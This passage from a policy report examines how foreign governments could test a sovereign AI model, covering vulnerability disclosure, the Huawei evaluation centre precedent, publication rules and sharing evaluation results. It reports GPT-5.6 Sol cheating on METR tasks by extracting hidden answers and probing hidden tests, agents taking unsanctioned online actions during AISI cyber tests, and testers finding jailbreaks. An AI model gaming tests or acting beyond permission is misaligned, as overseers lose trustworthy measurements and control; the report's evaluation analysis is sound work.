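The promise would also have to cover other countries. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* explains that Britain and the United States each exempt flaws that the other has shared. If GCHQ passed a flaw to the National Security Agency, it would be exempt from the American review of whether to tell the manufacturer. Canada has a similar framework, under which CSE, its signals intelligence agency, decides "exclusively" on the basis of the security of Canada and Canadians, so an owner state's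 interests would count only where they coincided with Canada's.

The owner state could hardly check whether Britain had kept its word. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the decision-makers come almost entirely from the intelligence community. Oversight has improved a little since then, because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's role gained a legal basis in December 2022. But he is a British official with no duty to report to the South Korean or French government.

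Keeping a flaw secret can hurt allies even when nobody intends it. The National Security Agency, Britain's closest intelligence partner, kept a flaw to itself, and someone stole a tool the agency used to exploit it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread with the help of that tool and cost Britain's health service about £92 million.

### The Huawei centre

The closest precedent for showing sensitive technology to another state's experts is the Cyber Security Evaluation Centre that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei opened it under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risks of using the company's equipment in national networks.

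Huawei owned the centre, but Britain had a great deal of control over it. All the staff (39 at the end of 2019) needed the same level of security clearance as intelligence service staff, and the NCSC sponsored their applications. The head of the NCSC, who also sat on GCHQ's board, chaired the centre's Oversight Board, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The other members came from government and British telecoms companies. The auditors Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. These details come from the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covers 2019.

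The staff examined Huawei's source code and had to confirm that the software running in British networks was built from it. They first tried in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei had sent only part of the code. Huawei appears to have supplied all of it since 2017. By the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed the match for eight product builds. A foreign institute that tests a sovereign model through queries would have a harder version of this problem, because it would have no code to compare.

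The Oversight Board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference caused the defects. A year later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reported good progress on particular faults but no overall improvement in quality.

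Since 2012 the centre had normally told the NCSC, the affected telecoms companies and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. If a flaw was of national importance, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei until Britain had protected itself. The board described such delays as rare, but one occurred in 2019, and for a time British officials knew how to attack Huawei's equipment while Huawei did not have the full details.

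The board noted that, besides finding flaws, the centre gave the government "insight into Huawei's UK strategies and product ranges". Derek Jones, a software engineer, wondered on his blog whether the centre's real purpose was to find weaknesses that GCHQ could use for spying, and pointed to the high clearance its staff needed. He offered no evidence, and the clearances could have an innocent explanation, since the staff also knew where Britain's own networks were weak. But Huawei had no way to disprove the suspicion, and a ministry that admitted foreign testers would face the same problem.

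### How far the precedent carries over

At Banbury, Britain inspected imported Huawei equipment that it was going to use, and it wanted the flaws fixed because they exposed British phone calls and internet traffic. If Britain tested a model that only Koreans used, a flaw would expose only Koreans, and British officials would have less reason to push for a quick repair or to rule out using the flaw themselves. The Huawei record may therefore make foreign testers look more forthcoming than they would be with a sovereign model.

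Huawei also had less bargaining power than a state would. It wanted to sell in Britain and accepted terms that few governments would accept. According to the 2021 report, the Oversight Board insisted that the NCSC must choose which products the centre examined "in its sole discretion", and objected when a contractual matter limited that choice in practice. An owner state that invites testers can set the scope itself and exclude its most sensitive model.

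Under Banbury's rules on who sees findings first, Ernst & Young recorded a fault when three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before the NCSC or the telecoms companies. A testing agreement for a sovereign model could reverse that order and require testers to show the owner state every finding before sending anything home.

Huawei's later laboratories in Germany and Belgium admitted network operators but not intelligence agencies, Fortune (2019) reported. An owner state could likewise admit the hospitals or companies that planned to use its model, and let them bring their own specialists. It would worry less about espionage, but the testers would lack the weapons knowledge that few people outside government have.

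Huawei gained little political goodwill from its openness. When the British government changed its policy on the company in 2020, the Oversight Board had no input into the decision, even though it had studied Huawei's products for six years. A state that opens its model to foreign testers should not expect the testers' government to treat it more kindly in a later dispute over trade or chips.

### Learning of a flaw before an enemy does

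If a government refuses testers because they might find a flaw, the flaw remains. A criminal or a hostile state may discover it later and will not report it. On this view, it is reasonable to let one friendly government know about the flaw for a short time in exchange for the chance to repair it.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system from the American company OpenAI that carries out tasks for users. In certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user, and the trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report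 one. A test agreed between governments would provide that channel.

Repeated testing also seems to help. The British institute's testers once found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, in minutes. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The developers may have made much of that progress on their own. The institute could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, so an owner state would get safeguards that take longer to bypass but still can be bypassed.

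The bargain depends on how fast the developer can make repairs. After the NCSC identified an outdated operating system in Huawei's equipment, repairs in the networks took 18 months to begin. By December 2019, engineers had updated or replaced only 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. Huawei also introduced a new major flaw while fixing a separate set of critical ones. Software on a developer's own servers is much easier to change than boards spread across a country, but a national developer that installs its model inside dozens of ministries and companies could be in a position closer to Huawei's than to OpenAI's. It would be sensible to measure how long a few ordinary updates take before inviting foreign testers to look for serious flaws.

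Some findings lead to repairs. A developer can train a model to resist a jailbreak, and an organisation can patch a program that the model has learned to attack. But if foreign testers find that a model is a year behind its rivals, the owner state has nothing to repair, and the testers' government knows about the lag. In that case the owner state gains only an independent measurement, which it may not want enough to let the testers in.

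The owner state can have its own staff sit beside the testers and see each result as it appears. If the foreign government then kept a flaw to itself, the flaw would be nearly useless, because the owner state would also know about it and could start repairing it. This protects the owner state better than a promise that nobody can verify. But the testers may still recognise the importance of a result that local staff overlook, which is a real danger if the state invited them because it lacked experts. Such a state would also struggle to copy Washington and repair its own systems first.

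### What an outside test might do to Korea's claims

Governments may also keep foreign testers out because they fear a bad result. No government is publicly known to have refused a foreign tester for this reason, and few would admit it. South Korea shows why a government might be tempted to, but what follows is inferred from how its competition has gone.

Models in the competition are meant to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models. In August 2026, vice minister Ryu Je-myung claimed that the latest results strengthened Korea's position as "one of the world's three leading AI powers", according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026). The ministry reported that Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, tenth in the world and the best outside the United States and China. All four entries scored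 above 31.

On that index, a score of 47 would meet the target only if the world's best model scored no more than about 49, and a score of 31 only if the best model scored under 33. The ministry dropped the entry that came closest on this measure because it scored lower on usability and practical application. A target like this lets a government choose the benchmark and the rival models. A foreign institute that published its own comparison, perhaps as a lag in months, would take that choice away.

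The ministry has published the teams' average scores and the gaps between best and worst, but not their individual rankings. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) cites an industry official who said there had been concern from the start that eliminated firms would look technically weak.

Naver Cloud's removal in January 2026 was a different kind of embarrassment. Its model failed the ministry's test of independence because it contained components from the Chinese company Alibaba. An outside tester could find such components in another national model by comparing the weights of both models, since copied parts will match. A tester limited to queries would have much less evidence, so this risk arises mainly when testers study a model's internals. Checking for borrowed components is also a legitimate part of a security test, because they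 can bring flaws with them.

Evidence from Korea also counts against the prestige objection. The ministry itself announced Naver Cloud's failure, and in September it chose the company to build the national security model, so the embarrassment evidently did not last. The ministry also paid an outside evaluator to score the August entries, and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that month that the competition's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". A minister who says so publicly might welcome testing by a foreign institute, at least for a model he expects to do well.

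A safety test can embarrass a government whether its model performs badly or well. If the testers report that the model could not complete any of the hacking tasks, the public may feel safer, but the opposition can ask whether the money was well spent. If the model completes them all, the result shows that the government has a model that is both capable and dangerous. Weak safeguards look bad in either case. A ministry might prefer a report that covers safeguards but not ability, because developers can improve safeguards before publication.

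The prestige objection has little force for an open-weight model, because foreigners can test it and publish the results without asking. The objection does matter for closed models, where its force depends largely on who decides what the public sees.

### Three rules for publication

| Rule | Example in another field | Likely effect on candour | Likely effect on public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the owner state only | IAEA security missions, unless the host publishes | The owner state can show more and the testers can be blunt | Low, because the public hears only what the ministry chooses to announce |
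| Publication with consent | The Huawei centre's annual reports | Both sides may soften the wording to reach agreement | Depends on whether bad results appear as well as good ones |
| Publication by right | Financial Action Task Force reports | The owner state may limit access or offer only its safest model | High, unless readers doubt the testers' motives |

The effects in the table are reasoned guesses. There appears to be no study of how much developers or governments hide under each rule.

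Under the strictest rule, only the owner state receives the report. But the testers' own government will usually learn the main findings too, because it employs the testers. Citizens of both countries, and any third country that might be at risk, would not see the findings. A ministry could announce that foreign experts had tested its model and let people assume the result was good. The agreement could at least forbid the ministry to mention the test unless it publishes a summary of the findings.

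Reports can be critical even when they require consent. The Huawei board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, agreed its 2020 report unanimously and decided that the report needed no confidential annex. The board still published its finding that Huawei had failed to follow its own rules for secure coding. But Huawei had strong reasons to agree, because refusing would have alarmed customers it wanted to keep. A ministry with no foreign customers would have less to lose by refusing.

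A veto over publication is most harmful if the owner state can use it after reading the results. Only favourable reports would then appear, and readers would eventually stop trusting them. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing before the test on what they would publish in every case, such as the model version, the subjects covered and a short statement of the results. They could delay publication for a fixed period to allow time for repairs, and permanently withhold working jailbreaks.

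The British institute has published detailed results for some private developers' models by name and reported on others anonymously. One study made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 unnamed models and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Leaving out the names protects a company that is one of many, but it would do little for a sovereign model, because readers could easily identify the only national model that a foreign institute had tested in Korean.

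The institute will also publish things that developers would presumably rather keep quiet. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the institute discovered agents had taken unsanctioned actions online during its tests. By 6 August 2026, nine days after the discovery, it had told the public and named Anthropic and OpenAI. The incident also embarrassed the institute, which makes the disclosure more credible. An owner state might take the disclosure as proof of honesty or as a warning that it would get little notice before publication.

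If a foreign institute has the right to publish its findings, its ministers may influence what it publishes and when. In 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the British institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His request promoted openness, but another leader could use the same influence to time a report on a foreign model to coincide with a trade negotiation. When CAISI reported on DeepSeek in 2025, the American commerce secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. A state whose model is tested could reasonably ask to publish a reply alongside the report, and for a publication date that neither government could change.

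In the same statement, Burnham said he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help make frontier models safe. Before the testers send their first query, a government that accepts the offer should settle who will see the findings, because it cannot take back what the testers learn.

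## Can one country's test stand in for another's?

A government can use another country's test result if it knows how the testers got it and would have accepted their method. In 2026 testers got very different scores from the same model after changing the software around it or the rule for marking its work. The models tested were privately built American ones and two Chinese open-weight ones. Nobody has publicly tried to share a test result for a sovereign model with another country, but testers would use much the same tools and run into the same problems.

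If Japan's institute had tested a closed Japanese model and South Korea wanted to rely on the result, the two governments would need to agree on seven things.

| What to hold fixed | What the two states would write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, which safeguards were on, and who hosted it |
| Elicitation | Prompts, reasoning effort, number of attempts, and how much text the model could read and write in each |
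| Tools | The software that ran the model, what it let the model remember, and any internet access |
| Scoring | What counts as success, who or what judges it, and how to treat cheating |
| Threshold for concern | The result at which each state would delay or restrict a model |
| Language | The languages tested, and who checked the answers |
| Period of validity | An end date, and the changes that would end it sooner |

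### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored on how much of each game a model solves and how few moves it needs compared with people. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

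The two scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, "max" for the lower one and "high" for the higher. At "high" in both harnesses, the gap was wider, 54.8 percent against 99.9 percent. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the harness with OpenAI's features. More effort didn't always help, since in the standard harness Astra scored 35.2 percent with none and 17.5 percent with low effort.

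OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company turned on retained reasoning and condensed histories. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point that settings affect scores.

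ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they answer different questions. To find out whether the Japanese model was better than its own, South Korea would want both tested in the same plain harness. To find out what a criminal could do with the Japanese model, it would want that model tested in the best harness a criminal could get. Many reports mixed up the two kinds of score by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so too.

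Foreign testers of a sovereign model might never learn that a better harness exists. A ministry that hoped for a reassuring result could let them use a generic one. The testing agreement should therefore require the developer to hand over the harness it uses in its own products, and the testers should report results with and without it.

### Three answers from the same runs

METR, a research non-profit, estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it scored cheating.

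| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. Excluding such attempts gave the widest interval because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

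The scoring rule also affects how Sol ranks against other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus. The right rule depends on what a government wants to know. A ministry that wants a model to write software would count a stolen answer as a failure, but a security agency might count it as a success because breaking into the test environment is a kind of hacking.

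If the two governments disagree about the rule, they can still share the transcripts. South Korea could then rescore Japan's runs its own way without access to the model. But rescoring could not correct for the prompts and exact task wording Japan used, which METR thinks also affect how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but it still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A second government might find the judgement more useful than the estimates, but it could not check the judgement without seeing those other scores. It would also want to know that OpenAI had to approve METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none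 of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Three runs in ten, or six

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed its 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. A government reading both reports might conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as likely to succeed.

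Ten attempts are too few to show that. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* completions in *n* independent attempts is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed. A 95 percent confidence interval contains the values of *p* that fit the result reasonably well. It runs from the *p* at which a result this high or higher would occur 2.5 percent of the time to the *p* at which a result this low or lower would be equally rare.

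| Checkpoint | Completed | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap between 26 and 65 percent, but overlap alone doesn't prove that the checkpoints are equally good. A direct comparison using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows that two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37 percent of the time. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent. A full attempt with an Opus model cost $85 in the institute's July study. At that price, all 84 attempts would cost about $7,100.

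A second government could still conclude that both checkpoints can complete the attack, since both did, and that an attacker who keeps trying has good odds. Five independent attempts would include at least one success 83 percent of the time if the true success rate is 30 percent, and 99 percent of the time if it is 60 percent. Even at 7 percent, the bottom of the earlier checkpoint's interval, the figure would be about 30 percent.

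The government could not tell from these runs whether the newer checkpoint was better. If its threshold for concern were a 50% chance of success, it could not tell whether either checkpoint had passed it. It also could not tell how the model would do against the country's own banks or ministries, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

Other evidence also suggests that the newer checkpoint was better. It completed the institute's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never had. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, the probability of so large a combined gap between equally capable checkpoints falls to about 7 percent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that the checkpoint Anthropic released to selected partners in April was about seven months ahead of the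 previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The earlier checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and some commentators had relied on evidence from it to say that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

The British institute's first result apparently also described a version that Anthropic's partners weren't using. Another government could have copied the result accurately and still been wrong about the model it was dealing with. When a state replaces the checkpoint of its sovereign model, it should have to tell every government that relies on a test of the old one.

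### How long a result stays valid

A finding that a model can do something holds until someone changes the model, but a finding that it can't may go out of date sooner, because testers learn to get more out of the same model. The British institute normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, so that it can compare results over the years. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. A government that read only the capped result might wrongly have concluded that the model couldn't do the sixth task reliably.

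Small samples make negative findings even weaker. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 31 percent.

Comparisons with other models become out of date fastest. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested exceeded even that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year. A report that placed a national model "close to the frontier" could be badly wrong within months, even though the model's own abilities had not changed. A testing agreement could therefore treat comparisons as valid for only a short time, perhaps three months, and positive findings as valid until the model or its tools change.

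### What the Network's guidance covers

In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) completed its first joint guidance for testers, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. It is written for outside evaluators in general, including private firms, so it is not an agreement about what governments will accept from one another.

Its advice on records would help a second government a great deal. Testers should define what they want to measure and why before they start. They should then record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on. They should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the automated judge's decisions, and compare a sample of those decisions with human ones. They should also report how uncertain the results are and any sign in the model's answers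 that it recognised the test.

The guidance also recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70 to 80 percent for improving the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Otherwise testers might find prompts that suit only the questions used for scoring, and overestimate the model. A government planning to rely on the score could ask for the log of discarded settings to see how the testers arrived at the final settings.

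NAAIMES advises testers to always use the same scoring criteria, but lets them adapt prompts and settings to a model when they want to measure the most it can do. Two institutes could follow this guidance and still get results as different as Astra's. Their records would show why the results differed, but the governments would have to decide which result to use.

The guidance leaves out much of what matters for dangerous abilities, including tests of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, and how to interpret results. It does say that many of its practices also apply to agents. It leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. There is also no reliable way yet to measure whether a model has noticed that it is being tested if its output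 doesn't mention the test.

Of the seven conditions, the guidance covers the model version, elicitation and scoring well, and tools only in part. It has no rules on testing in several languages, on thresholds for concern or on how long a result stays valid. Two governments could use it now to recognise each other's scores on a simple question-and-answer test, but not a score from a long hacking exercise, let alone a verdict that a model is safe to release. UK AISI says the members plan to work on agents next.

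Secrecy may limit how far any guidance can go. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian institute, recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI's summary, it also recommends withholding sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons or hacking and lessons from jailbreaks. Another government would need these details to check a finding about weapons. Governments with an agreement on classified information could exchange them privately, but a third country would have to take the result on trust.

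### Which findings travel

A finding about a known attack generally applies in other countries too. If Japanese testers show that a model can exploit a particular flaw in a web browser, the same attack should work in South Korea on the same version of the browser. The language of the test hardly matters, because an attacker can write to the model in whichever language works best. The British and American tests of GLM-5.2 agreed, which is some evidence that different institutes get similar results on questions of this kind.

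Broader summaries are less useful to other countries. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind across several subjects, while AISI's range of 4 to 7 months covered only hacking. A government that used the American figure to plan its cyber defences might think it had more time than it did.

Attackers can choose the language in which a model refuses least. An attack that works in English therefore matters in every country, but safeguards need local testing because a good result in English gives South Korea little assurance. Testing for fraud depends even more on local knowledge, since a convincing fake message from a Korean bank has to use the right level of politeness and mention procedures that customers recognise. Korean speakers would have to write the fraud tests and judge the answers, especially as automated scorers are less reliable in some languages than in others.

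Links to national infrastructure also require local testing. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview first failed it in the parts involving ordinary office computers, so that failure didn't show whether the model could handle the industrial part. A Korean power company would learn more from a test on a copy of its own control systems, with its own defences running.

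The number of flaws a model finds depends on whose software it searches. Epoch AI found that after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations reported serious flaws at well over twice their 2025 rate in April and more than three times that rate in May. Higher spending may explain part of the increase. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A ministry could not use either result to predict how many flaws the model would find in the ministry's own code.

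The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a member of the Network, goes further. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), it argues that evaluators should test whole applications as well as the models inside them, because people use a model only through an application. South Korea could learn from Japan's test what the model can do, but if a Korean hospital connected the model to patient records, it would create a system that nobody in Japan had tested.

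### Should governments wait until they agree?

If governments have to settle all seven conditions before they accept each other's results, they may never start. The Network completed its first guidance about 20 months after its launch, and that guidance covers only the simpler kinds of test. At the growth rate the British institute estimated in February, the length of hacking task that leading models could complete would have grown about nineteenfold in those 20 months. South Korea would learn more from an imperfect Japanese test than from no test at all.

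But the seven conditions determine how much a government can rely on a result, and even a weak result can serve a modest purpose. South Korea could act on a Japanese finding that a model completed an attack even if the Japanese testers had used unfamiliar prompts, because better prompts would only make the model more dangerous. It should be much more careful with a finding that the model failed, and could ask to repeat a sample of the tests or use the result only to decide what to test next. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute similarly advises evaluators with little money to decide which results would change the next step, start with light tests, and investigate further only if those find something.

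Countries can also accept each other's test results without first agreeing on thresholds, as they do in the OECD's system for chemical data. They need a common threshold only to fully recognize each other's verdicts.

Record-keeping can't wait, because nobody can reconstruct a missing log afterwards. It is also the part the Network's members have already agreed on. Japan could send its logs with the result, and also run the same tests on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. South Korea could then download that model and repeat the tests. If it got a similar score, it would have some reason to trust the Japanese testers' work on the closed model. If it got a much higher score, the Japanese testers had probably underestimated the closed model too, and South Korea could ask them to test it again before anyone relied on the result.
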